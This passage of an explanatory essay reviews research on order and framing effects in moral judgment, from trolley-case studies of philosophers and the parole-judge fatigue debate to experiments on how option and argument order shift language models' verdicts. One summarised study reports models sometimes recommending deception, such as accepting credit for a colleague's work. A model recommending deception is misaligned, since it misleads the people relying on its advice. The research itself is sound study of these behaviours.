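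Endorsement of some principles did vary with which case participants had read, though not with the order of the cases. Participants also judged whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop called the personal harm *better*, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Reading about a trap door hardly seems a reason to change one's mind about this. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference on that principle, but they endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect more often after Push (60%) than after Drop (50%), even though the doctrine treats the two cases identically.

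There is therefore strong evidence that case order affects philosophers' verdicts, but mixed evidence that it affects their principles. This is partly good news for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher whose principles do not change with question order can check her verdicts against them, provided she did not derive those principles from verdicts that order had affected.

### Why Switch moves more than Push

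Wiegmann and colleagues noticed this lopsidedness in earlier research and designed an experiment to study it. Fifty participants at the University of Göttingen read five cases in which a train is about to kill three workers. The cases ran from Push to a standard switch case, each only slightly different from the next. Half of the participants started with Push and half with the switch case. They rated their agreement with the action in each case from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders, while the switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last.

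Participants who started by disapproving were less likely to change their judgment than those who started by approving. Only three of the 20 who first opposed the push later changed to approval, while eleven of the 17 who first approved of the switch had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push. Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the small steps between cases made the effect unusually strong, because no case looked fundamentally different from the one before it.

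One of their two speculative explanations is that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Parents have a reason ready when they forbid a child to play with knives, but they don't explain why the child may breathe. Someone who condemns pushing may settle on a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which would also make the action wrong in every case that follows.

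The other is *emotional carry-over*, which derives from Joshua Greene's work on moral judgment and the brain. Push provokes an aversion that lingers when Switch comes next and makes a normally acceptable act seem worse. When Switch comes first, it prompts a calm weighing of lives, which does little to restrain the aversion to Push.

Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann later developed a third explanation, the *causal-structure account*, which Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) set out and test in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*. Push has a single causal chain, in which the push leads to one death and the death leads to the rescue of the five. In Switch the chain forks, and the lever leads separately to the rescue and to the death. On this account, people who read Switch alone attend mostly to the rescue branch. People who have just read Push have a path from an act to a death in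 mind, so they notice the same kind of path in Switch and judge it more harshly. Reading Switch first does not shift verdicts on Push, because Push has no path to the rescue that bypasses the death.

An earlier test favoured the causal account. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a case in which the agent saves five people by pushing them off the tracks, which lets the train kill someone further along. If aversion to Push spills over, it should affect this case too. The causal account predicts no order effect, because neither case's causal structure maps onto the other's, and none appeared.

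Mihailov and colleagues then tried removing the emotion from the cases. With 162 participants, they first confirmed the usual pattern, in which Switch became less acceptable after Push but judgments of Push did not change. Next they replaced the push with a remote-controlled trap door. The gap between the two cases was still larger when Switch came first, but neither case's rating changed significantly on its own. Finally, they replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups and someone can divert it toward one cup. In the other, someone can throw a cup to stop a toy truck. The researchers asked 311 participants whether the one cup should be broken. Diverting became less acceptable after throwing, and throwing became more acceptable after diverting.

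Few people feel much aversion to breaking a teacup, so the emotional account does not easily explain this result. Neither does the causal account, which predicts that only one verdict will change. When Mihailov and colleagues asked 333 other participants whether breaking the cup violated a household rule, order made no difference. They think their results overall support the causal account, but say that it needs to allow for the moral status of whatever is sacrificed, and that they cannot yet explain effects in both directions.

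Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings also pose a problem for the causal account. In their much larger sample, Push became slightly more acceptable after Switch, by 0.3 points, and Drop by 0.5. A sample of fifty is too small to detect shifts of that size reliably. Drop has the same causal chain as Push, so on that account neither should have moved. A less ambitious explanation is that people pull their second rating toward their first, but less so when they have a firm opinion about the second case, and their opinions are firmest about Push.

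A wish for consistency cannot fully explain these order effects, however. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, acted as judges. In one, a patient with either multiple sclerosis or depression wants to end his life on hospital premises so that his organs can save two others. In each pair of cases, one verdict was stable and the other depended on order, but some of the unstable verdicts moved away from the verdict on the earlier case. Attempts to produce the same effect by drawing people's attention to the relevant facts failed. The lopsided pattern is well established, but nobody has fully explained it.

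### The expertise defence

Most of the early evidence against case judgments came from laypeople. According to the *expertise defence*, it is therefore little evidence about philosophers, who are trained in their field as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral Intuitions* that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 data showed slight differences but no good evidence that philosophers' intuitions were better. Philosophers rated Push and Switch a little less harshly than the comparison group did, and they were less inclined to gamble in the disaster scenarios.

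Poor general reasoning doesn't explain why case order and wording affect philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note earlier findings that philosophers do better than others on short maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students are unusually good at evaluating arguments. Such skill seems not to protect people from framing. In another experiment, intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students on the disease problem.

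Horvath and Wiegmann extended the tests from order to five framing effects, each adapted to a moral case. One case, Focus, resembles Switch. Carl, standing on a pier, can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Half of the participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. Other cases tested the effects of using "saved" or "die", of adding an irrelevant option, and of a supposed difference between judging one's own act and judging someone else's.

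Among philosophers, only the effect of the "saved" or "die" wording was significant by the usual two-sided test. It was also the largest effect, even though it is the best known of the five. With a more lenient one-sided test, three of the five effects were significant among philosophers and four among laypeople. The supposed difference between judgments of one's own acts and of other people's was probably not real in either group.

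Horvath and Wiegmann's claim that philosophers have a genuine advantage in Focus goes a little beyond their evidence. Only laypeople were significantly affected, but an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. When Schwitzgebel asked about this, Wiegmann conceded that the Focus result would not be significant after correcting for testing five effects, though he would bet that it replicates. Every participant also read the five cases in the same order, with all the framings pointing the same way, so the earlier cases may have affected answers to the later ones.

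Their broader lesson seems right. The expertise defence may hold for some influences and not others, but a philosopher cannot tell by reflection alone which ones she resists. The defence was meant to let philosophers go on trusting their judgments without experiments, so it loses much of its appeal if experiments are needed to establish where they are reliable.

A defender can still object that questionnaires measure the wrong thing, because philosophers at work don't have to rate each case before seeing the next and may think about a pair of cases for years. But they still encounter the cases in some order. In a 2008 article, Michael Otsuka wonders whether philosophers accept Thomson's verdict on the looping track only because she introduced it alongside the ordinary trolley case. He once showed undergraduates Push and then a looping version of it before they had seen the trolley case. In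 a show of hands, most of those willing to give an opinion thought the killing impermissible in both. In response, Schwitzgebel says that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relation between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends. Both the classroom vote and the look at published papers are weak evidence.

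### Shifted ratings and reversed verdicts

A rating can move without the verdict changing. Wiegmann and colleagues imagine two groups reading differently worded versions of Switch and rating it on their six-point scale. Everyone in one group answers 6 and everyone in the other answers 4. The difference would be highly significant, yet every participant would agree that the agent should act. Wiegmann and colleagues argue that only a change in the number of people for and against an action shows that intuitions are seriously flawed. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses a less demanding standard that also counts shifts in ratings.

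Their own experiment passes the stricter test. When the switch case came first, 18 of 25 participants approved of acting in it, and when Push came first, 18 of 25 disapproved of acting in the switch case. (A table in the same paper implies 17 in each group, but the majority would still reverse.) The majority verdict also reversed, or nearly did, for the three intermediate cases, but not for Push.

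Group figures like these don't show how many individuals would have answered differently in the other order, but they do limit the possible range. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, for example, 94% approved of diverting the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% did when it came after Push. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 16% of people have a verdict that depends on the order. The share is higher if some people would approve *only* after Push, but they can be at most 6%, because only 6% disapproved when Switch came first. If the full 6% would do so, another 22% would approve only when Switch came first. So at most 28% have an order-dependent verdict, and at least 72% would give the same answer either way.

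The same calculation gives a larger effect for the disaster scenarios. Since 32% of philosophers gambled under one wording and 79% under the other, the choices of at least 47% must have depended on the wording. It is reasonable to think that case order doesn't affect most people's verdicts on an ordinary trolley case, but not to assume the same stability when outcomes are described as "200 saved" or "600 dead".

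The 2015 trolley ratings are harder to interpret as reversals. The average rating for Switch crossed the midpoint of the scale, but many participants may have moved only from mild approval to neutrality.

### Whether people could revise their first answer

If order effects are a form of learning, as Horne and Livengood suggest some of them are, a person who judges Switch and then reads Push should want to change her first answer. What the experiments show depends heavily on whether she can do so.

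The software in the Göttingen experiment showed one case at a time and prevented participants from changing earlier ratings. Participants in the first of the legal studies had to decide the first case before they saw the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) don't report in their main text whether participants could return to an earlier page, and nothing in the design invited them to. Some of the difference observed in these experiments could therefore disappear if all participants had a chance to revise their earlier answers.

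Comparing how often people rate the two cases alike does not avoid the problem. Suppose someone rates Switch 3, then reads Push and decides that both acts are equally bad and should get a 5. If she cannot change the 3, she has to either call pushing mildly good or record a difference she no longer believes in. People who read Push first do not face this choice. Some of the gap between 24% and 45% could come from people who were stuck with their first answer.

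The question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect provides the cleanest evidence against the learning explanation, because participants answered it after reading all the cases and had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. But this evidence is also the least secure, because the question showed a large order effect in 2012 and none in 2015.

A second kind of evidence against the learning explanation is that philosophers who already knew the cases showed no smaller an order effect, though they presumably had little left to learn from them. A defender of the explanation could say that Push reminded them of something they knew but were not thinking about. That may well be true, but it is much less flattering to philosophers than learning, because it means that a professional's verdict on Switch depends on which considerations she happens to have in mind, even when she knows all of them.

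The obvious experiment is to show philosophers every case, tell them about the order effect and let them revise all their answers. Aaron Maltais suggested something close to this in response to Schwitzgebel's report of the 2012 results. Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't know how it would turn out. The warning might well reduce the effect, but it might also increase it by strengthening people's wish to be consistent, which he and Cushman suspect is part of the cause. He added that even if the answers became stable, they might be the wrong ones.

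## Whether fatigue and limited attention distort human moral judgment

The order effects in philosophers appear within a minute or two, too soon for fatigue to explain them. The claim that language models judge better than people partly because they never tire therefore needs separate evidence that tired people judge cases differently. The evidence usually cited is a study of parole judges in Israel.

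### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest a change in their terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. Each judge decided about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

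At the start of each session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal. Each of the eight judges ruled more favourably at the beginning of sessions than at the end. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments, and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. The fall to almost zero is partly due to a few very long sessions. Counting only 80% of the cases in each session gives a drop of about 45 points.

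Danziger and colleagues suspect that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then defaulted to the easiest ruling, which was to refuse the prisoner's request. Refusing does seem to have been easier, since unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable ones 7.4, and the written verdicts averaged 47 words for unfavourable rulings and 90 for favourable ones. But nobody measured how tired the judges were, and because every break included a meal, the data cannot separate the effects of rest from those of food.

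About 48% of the unfavourable rulings postponed the case, usually by about a month, so roughly 31% of all rulings were postponements and 33% were refusals. A judge who postpones a case before lunch may have put off deciding whether the prisoner deserves release, rather than changed her mind about it.

Board members at the hearings had not noticed the pattern, whatever its cause. Danziger and colleagues described three possible patterns to 16 parole board members and asked which one fitted the judges' decisions. Fifteen said that a case's position made no difference, and one thought that later prisoners did better.

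### Was the order random?

If prisoners with weaker cases tended to come last in a session, judges would refuse more requests then even if they weren't tired. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people involved in the hearings, examined 227 decisions from 12 further hearing days, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

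This objection can explain only part of the fall. Even if a session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, favourable rulings would drop by 20 points at those success rates, less than half the smaller estimate of the fall. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remains after controlling for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was as steep.

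Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, suggested that a judge who never tired could produce much of the same curve by managing her time sensibly. He simulated a judge who decides 10,000 cases in random order without error, 36% of them favourably. Favourable rulings take her longer, as they did in the real data. She works in sessions of about an hour and takes her break early if the next case looks likely to run past the end of the session.

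With five minutes left in the session, the judge has time for only 12% of the favourable cases but 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, only about 13% of the cases she can fit in are favourable (0.36 × 0.12 against 0.64 × 0.46). The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the share of favourable rulings there. Her rulings therefore become less favourable as a session goes on, although she would have decided every case the same way at any time.

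Danziger and colleagues also left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, because few sessions ran that long. Glöckner showed that this exclusion can produce a downward slope even if the judge doesn't know how long the next case will take. Cases that overrun the session are more likely to be long, favourable ones, so dropping the final cases removes more of them. In his simulation, the exclusion produced a fall of roughly 15 points.

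Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, but he lists several limits to this explanation. His simulated sessions start with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the real sessions. The real judges were also lenient at the start of the day, when they were unlikely to have long cases left over from the day before. Finally, the larger estimates assume that judges could guess how long the next case would take, but Danziger and colleagues report that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared.

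Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, tested both objections on 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 60% to about 30%. With controls for the facts of the case, each further place in the queue lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, so the tenth prisoner's chance would be about 12 points lower than the first's.

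If time management explained the effect of position, longer cases would come at the start of a session, but Meier and colleagues found no such pattern. Prisoners who came later had lawyers less often, but the effect remained when the researchers reweighted the data to balance this difference. It also remained, though somewhat smaller, when they dropped the first three or the last three cases of each session.

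Two of the four authors had also worked on the original study, and nobody outside that group has published comparable data from these boards. Still, the new figures are better evidence than the old ones, and the effect now seems real but much smaller than in the famous graph. The extra refusals don't seem to have come from better judgment of who was dangerous, since prisoners who appeared later in a session were more likely to be back in prison by 2013.

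The effect may also be limited to parole boards. Meier and colleagues mention a study by Plonsky and others in which asylum judges, who hear up to five cases a day, were *less* likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants.

### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation on a theory that Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used it have less left for the next task, a state called *ego depletion*. In the standard experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control and the other does an easier version. Both groups then do a second demanding task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

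Psychologists usually report the gap between depleted and rested people as *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. An early meta-analysis of the published experiments put *d* at 0.62. If that were right, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 67% of the time. But Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that another meta-analysis, which corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, arrived at a figure close to zero.

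Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants. It found *d* = 0.04, which means a depleted person would do worse than a non-depleted one about 51% of the time. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports that the Many Labs 3 collaboration also failed to find the effect. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021), reports *d* = 0.06 from 36 laboratories and over 3,500 participants.

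Defenders of the theory reply that the tasks did not deplete anybody. In the original version of the task that the 23 laboratories used, participants got into the habit of crossing out every letter *e* in a text. They then had to break the habit by following complicated rules about which ones to leave, and the text was hard to read. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the replication kept the complicated rules but not the habit or the hard-to-read text. This complaint is fair, but it is weaker because the original researchers had supported the protocol before any laboratory ran it, according to *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, written by one of the organisers. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, likewise dispute that the 36-laboratory study counts against the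 theory.

The dispute matters less for parole judges than it seems to. A null result in the laboratory after a few minutes of crossing out letters does not show that a judge is as careful with her twentieth prisoner as with her first. But the replications do remove the main independent reason for expecting a large effect. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to *d* = 1.96, about three times the most generous laboratory estimate, which is one more reason to think that something besides tiredness shaped the original graph.

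### Fatigue in hospitals and clinics

*Decision fatigue*, a broader idea than ego depletion, is the claim that making many decisions is tiring and makes later ones worse, whatever the mechanism. Most of the research comes from medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

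Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that such findings are weaker than they look, because researchers have rarely said in advance how fatigue should change decisions. Tired judges supposedly refuse requests, while tired doctors supposedly grant them. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, predicted that Australian doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, benzodiazepines and opioids as they tired, reasoning that prescribing these takes less effort. Each prediction is reasonable on its own, but a researcher who looks at the data first can attribute a change in either direction to fatigue.

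Scheduling is another problem. If sicker patients book later appointments, their doctors will prescribe more in the afternoon without being any more tired.

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with data from a Swedish telephone line, where specialised nurses listen to callers and rate the urgency of their problems on a five-level scale. Calls are distributed among the nurses essentially at random. The researchers first explored 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, and settled on two. One compares nurses who have worked for hours with nurses who have just arrived, during the overlap between the morning and afternoon shifts, when both groups take the same mix of calls. The other compares judgments before and after a break in a run of intense calls.

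They then submitted their predictions and methods as a Registered Report, which the journal accepted before they ran the final tests. They predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and give more urgent ratings on average. Neither prediction held. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

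This is the best designed of the field studies, and it is strong evidence against the idea that fatigue distorts expert decisions in general. Andersson and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out weaker effects or effects in particular settings. A nurse's urgency rating is also some way from a moral judgment, because she is estimating how sick somebody is and may have a fixed list of questions to guide her. A parole judge has more discretion and comes closer to making a moral judgment, since he weighs a prisoner's claim to freedom against the risk to other people.

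The experiments on philosophers test the effects of order and wording, not tiredness. None of the 23 studies covered by *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) comes from philosophy. Thirteen come from healthcare, five from finance, two from the courts and one each from librarianship, parenting and a mix of organisations. Philosophers can usually stop when they are tired, so fatigue may matter less for them than for an ethics committee with thirty files to clear by five o'clock.

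### Load, hurry and lost sleep

Experiments on whether fatigue and limited attention change moral verdicts mostly test a theory by Joshua Greene, whose work also inspired the emotional carry-over explanation of order effects. The theory holds that people condemn pushing the hiker because of a quick emotional reaction, while approving of it takes slow, effortful thought. Anything that reduces people's capacity for such thought should therefore make them less willing to sacrifice one person for five.

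Greene and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, asked people to judge dilemmas while they watched a stream of digits and pressed a button at each 5. The extra task slowed only the judgments that favoured saving the greater number, and it did not change how often people made them. The participants seem to have needed longer to reach verdicts they would have reached anyway.

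Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, found that people under time pressure were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but only in dilemmas where saving the many means using an innocent person in a severe moral violation.

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) had more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judge four trolley-type dilemmas, some under time pressure and others under mental load. Neither affected their verdicts. The sample was larger than in the earlier studies, so this result deserves more weight, at least for dilemmas like these. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's report that philosophers and non-philosophers judged pushing more harshly when made to wait and reflect.

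There is less evidence on sleep. Killgore and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of 53 Hours of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgment*, tested 26 healthy adults when they were rested and again after more than two days awake. The participants took longer over the emotionally charged dilemmas the second time, but not over the others. Meier and colleagues cite a study by Cho, Barnes and Guarana, who used the change to daylight saving time as a natural experiment and found that judges sentenced more harshly when short of sleep. A small shift in mood can change a sentence more easily than a firm opinion about whether to push somebody off a bridge, because a judge chooses a number on a long scale.

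### Tiredness and the number of cases a person can compare

A rested person still cannot attend to everything. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on *rational inattention*, a theory from economics in which taking in information has a cost and people buy only as much of it as seems worthwhile. In the standard version, the probability of choosing option *i* is

P(*i*) = P₀(*i*) e^(u(*i*)/λ) / Σⱼ P₀(*j*) e^(u(*j*)/λ)

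where u(*i*) is how good the option really is, P₀(*i*) is how often the person chooses it over all cases, and λ is the cost of information. When λ is small, the merits of the case decide the answer. When it is large, habit does.

Suppose an ethics committee member approves 80% of applications, and refusing the one in front of her is better than approving it by two units. She refuses it 93% of the time if λ is 0.5, 65% if λ is 1, and 40% if λ is 2. (These figures keep her overall approval rate fixed, although in the full theory it would also shift with λ.) Andersson and colleagues represent fatigue as a rise in λ. But λ is above zero even when she is rested, so she will sometimes approve a bad application then too.

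Rest should reverse the effects of fatigue but not change the ordinary limit on attention. Favorable parole rulings became more common again after meals, which initially made fatigue an attractive explanation. Neither fatigue nor limited attention explains the order effects in philosophers, who read two short cases and could easily keep both in mind.

Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, estimated that people can hold only about four items in mind at once when they cannot rehearse or group them. One trolley case already has several features that matter, including the number of people at risk, whether the victim is used as a means, and whether the agent touches him. The limit should matter more when there are many cases to reconcile, as in reflective equilibrium. Comparing every pair among the 23 cases in a parole judge's day, for example, would take 253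 comparisons.

People who cannot compare a case with all the others may compare it with the last few. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found signs of the *gambler's fallacy* in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. This is the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely, so a judge who has just granted several requests leans toward refusing the next. The parole judges, by contrast, were more likely to rule favourably the more favourably they had ruled so far that day. This could reflect a generous mood, or only that similar prisoners appeared on the same day.

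Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), in *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, come closest to directly testing how limited attention affects moral verdicts. Their participants judged 24 dilemmas about killing one person to save others and took tests of *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with higher scores judged the dilemmas more consistently. They may also differ in other ways, such as patience with long questionnaires, so the correlation does not show that memory was the cause. The dilemmas also came one at a time. An experiment on the limit itself would have to vary how many cases people must reconcile at once and let some of them keep notes. Notes would help with remembering the cases, but people would still have to decide which ones to compare.

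## How the order of cases, arguments and options moves model verdicts

A language model can compare thirty cases without notes because the text of every case stays in its context window, but three kinds of order in that text can still affect its moral verdicts. The first is the order of the options within a question, such as which of two wrongs a researcher lists first. The second is the order of the arguments for and against an act, whether a user puts them in one message or spreads them over several. The third is the order of the questions in a conversation, because the model answers later questions with its earlier answers in the context window. Experiments on these kinds of order have produced quite different results, so asking simply whether language models "have order effects" is not very useful.

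### The order of the options

Position bias tends to change the verdict in close cases but not in clear ones. Suppose a model with no preference between two options picks the first one 60% of the time, and that without this bias it would call a theft worse than a lie 55% of the time. With the bias, it would call the theft worse about 65% of the time when the theft is listed first and about 45% when it is listed second, so the more likely verdict flips. If the model would otherwise call the theft worse 90% of the time, the two figures are about 93% and 86%, and the more likely verdict stays the same. (This assumes that the bias adds a fixed amount to the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other.) *Consistency Is Not Validity* found its 14.3% flip rate on ambiguous scenarios, and the rate would probably be lower on clear ones.

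Such a pull could have several causes. A language model processes text from left to right, so it reads the second option with the first already in context, but not the reverse. The labels may also matter. "1" and "2", or "A" and "B", occur with different frequencies in the training text, and a model that leans toward one label will lean toward whichever option carries it. Post-training could strengthen either tendency if the answers it rewarded happened to favour one position. The effects of position and label are hard to separate because option 1 nearly always comes first.

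*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests how the order of two options affects a whole set of verdicts. It compares seven kinds of wrongdoing from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. The seven are physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and offences against liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers gave each of the 21 possible pairs to five models, at six levels of severity and in both orders. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from each model instead of sampling answers. Repeating a prompt should therefore return the same numbers, so almost any change between the two orders must come from the order.

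The researchers tested whether the verdicts were *transitive*. If a model judges physical harm worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect for authority, it should also judge physical harm worse than disrespect for authority. If it instead judges disrespect for authority worse than physical harm, no single ranking of the wrongs can explain its verdicts. The easiest test to pass requires one ranking such that, in every pair, the model judges the higher-ranked wrong to be worse at least half of the time. Of the 60 sets of verdicts, 36 passed, but only 8 did when the researchers raised the requirement from half to 90%. Only 13 sets passed a different test, which lets a model draw on several rankings as if it held more than one moral outlook.

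Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the circular judgments that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. GPT-5.2's results stayed the same at three of the six levels and DeepSeek V3.2's at one. Results for Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast changed at every level. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

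A low flip rate for single verdicts could change the rankings of 26 in 30 sets, because two rankings of seven items differ if even one of the 21 pairs is reversed. If each pair had an independent 9% chance of flipping, about 87% of the sets would change, as observed. The result is therefore compatible with a flip rate for single verdicts no higher than the 14.3% in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. This instability matters less to an ethicist who wants to know which of two acts is worse than to one who wants the model's whole scale of values.

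Passing the test is also weaker evidence of moral judgment than it seems, because a model can pass through position bias alone. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and a researcher prints each pair so that physical harm precedes unfairness, unfairness precedes disloyalty, and so on down a fixed list. The model's verdicts would be perfectly transitive, and its ranking would match the list. If the researcher reversed every pair, the ranking would reverse too. Grok's ranking in the set above came close to a complete reversal, which a strong position bias could produce.

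The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over all severity levels and both orders. This gave four of the five models a clean ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings those models gave in any single set. The researchers call this an *aggregation artifact*, a structure that the averaging itself creates. This criticism of averaging may be too harsh. Averaging over the two orders should cancel a pull toward one position, but averaging over six severity levels mixes different questions, and the analysis did both at once.

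All five models answered without deliberating, because the method reads the first token of the reply. Models that reason first might be steadier. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied models choosing between an honest and a deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a colleague's work, and you can correct the manager or accept the praise. The models chose honesty more often after reasoning than when they had to answer at once. The researchers then paraphrased each dilemma, changing the word choice, punctuation and order of the options. They also sampled five answers to each unchanged dilemma. In both tests, deceptive recommendations flipped far more often than honest ones.

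Plain resampling gives a baseline for how often answers flip by chance, and chance alone could explain some of the asymmetry between deception and honesty. If a model recommends honesty in 80% of its answers to a dilemma, a first answer in favour of deception will flip on 80% of repeats and a first answer in favour of honesty on 20%, even if deception verdicts are not especially fragile. Because the paraphrases changed both the wording and the option order, Yuan and colleagues cannot say how many flips came from the order.

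### The order of the arguments

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, tested the effect of argument order. It started from 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, half about everyday life and half about riskier choices that an AI agent might face. Each comes with one argument for an act and one against. In an everyday example, somebody with a small budget needs supplies for a charity event, and the cheap goods at the dollar store come from sweatshops.

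A scripted user described the dilemma, gave both arguments, and at the end asked, "So what do I do?" The script varied in four ways:

- The argument for the act came before or after the argument against it.
- Both arguments came in one message, or each came in its own message with a reply from the model in between.
- The user expressed no opinion, or said "I think I should", or said "I think I should not".
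- The user added nothing else, or a relevant new fact, or small talk about something like the weather. The new fact and the small talk also came in versions typed entirely in capital letters.

Each dilemma had 60 versions, which came to 48,000 conversations across four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). The models answered in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each recommendation on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

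Reversing the order of the arguments switched the recommendation between doing the act and not doing it in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the arguments in separate messages instead of one switched it in 10 to 24%. When the arguments came in separate messages, all four models leaned toward whichever came last, a pattern known as a *recency effect*. Order had no reliable effect on the average recommendation when both arguments were in the same message.

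The table shows Tennant and colleagues' estimates converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1.66 means that the odds of a recommendation more favourable to the act were 1.66 times as high, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

| Model | Supporting argument last, separate messages | Supporting argument last, one message | User says "I should" and not "I should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
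| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.61 |

No figure in the one-message column differs reliably from 1, and neither does Claude's figure for the user's opinion. For GPT-5.4 Pro, which argument came last mattered about as much as which opinion the user expressed. Claude showed a recency effect for objections, which moved it more when they came in a later message, but not for supporting arguments.

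The model has seen both arguments by the time of the final question, so in Horne and Livengood's terms this is a genuine ordering effect, not an updating effect, and learning from the arguments does not explain it. One possible defence is that the order gives the model information about the user. A person who brings up the sweatshops only after hearing advice to buy may be having second thoughts. Tennant and colleagues mention that users may raise a later consideration to win the model over, and three of the four models did respond to users' stated opinions. But Claude hardly responded to stated opinions and still showed the recency effect, so deference to the user cannot be the whole explanation. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that the effect arises because models of this type are poor at keeping track of a situation that changes as the text goes on.

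### Noise in the argument experiment

The DeepMind study did not measure how much its results vary when the same conversation is repeated. The researchers set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed, and ran each conversation once, citing the cost of running more. They acknowledge that these settings do not make a model's output perfectly repeatable. Small differences can also grow over a free-text conversation, because the first reply becomes part of the context for the second. The rater adds noise too, because it may score a recommendation near the middle of the scale on either side of zero.

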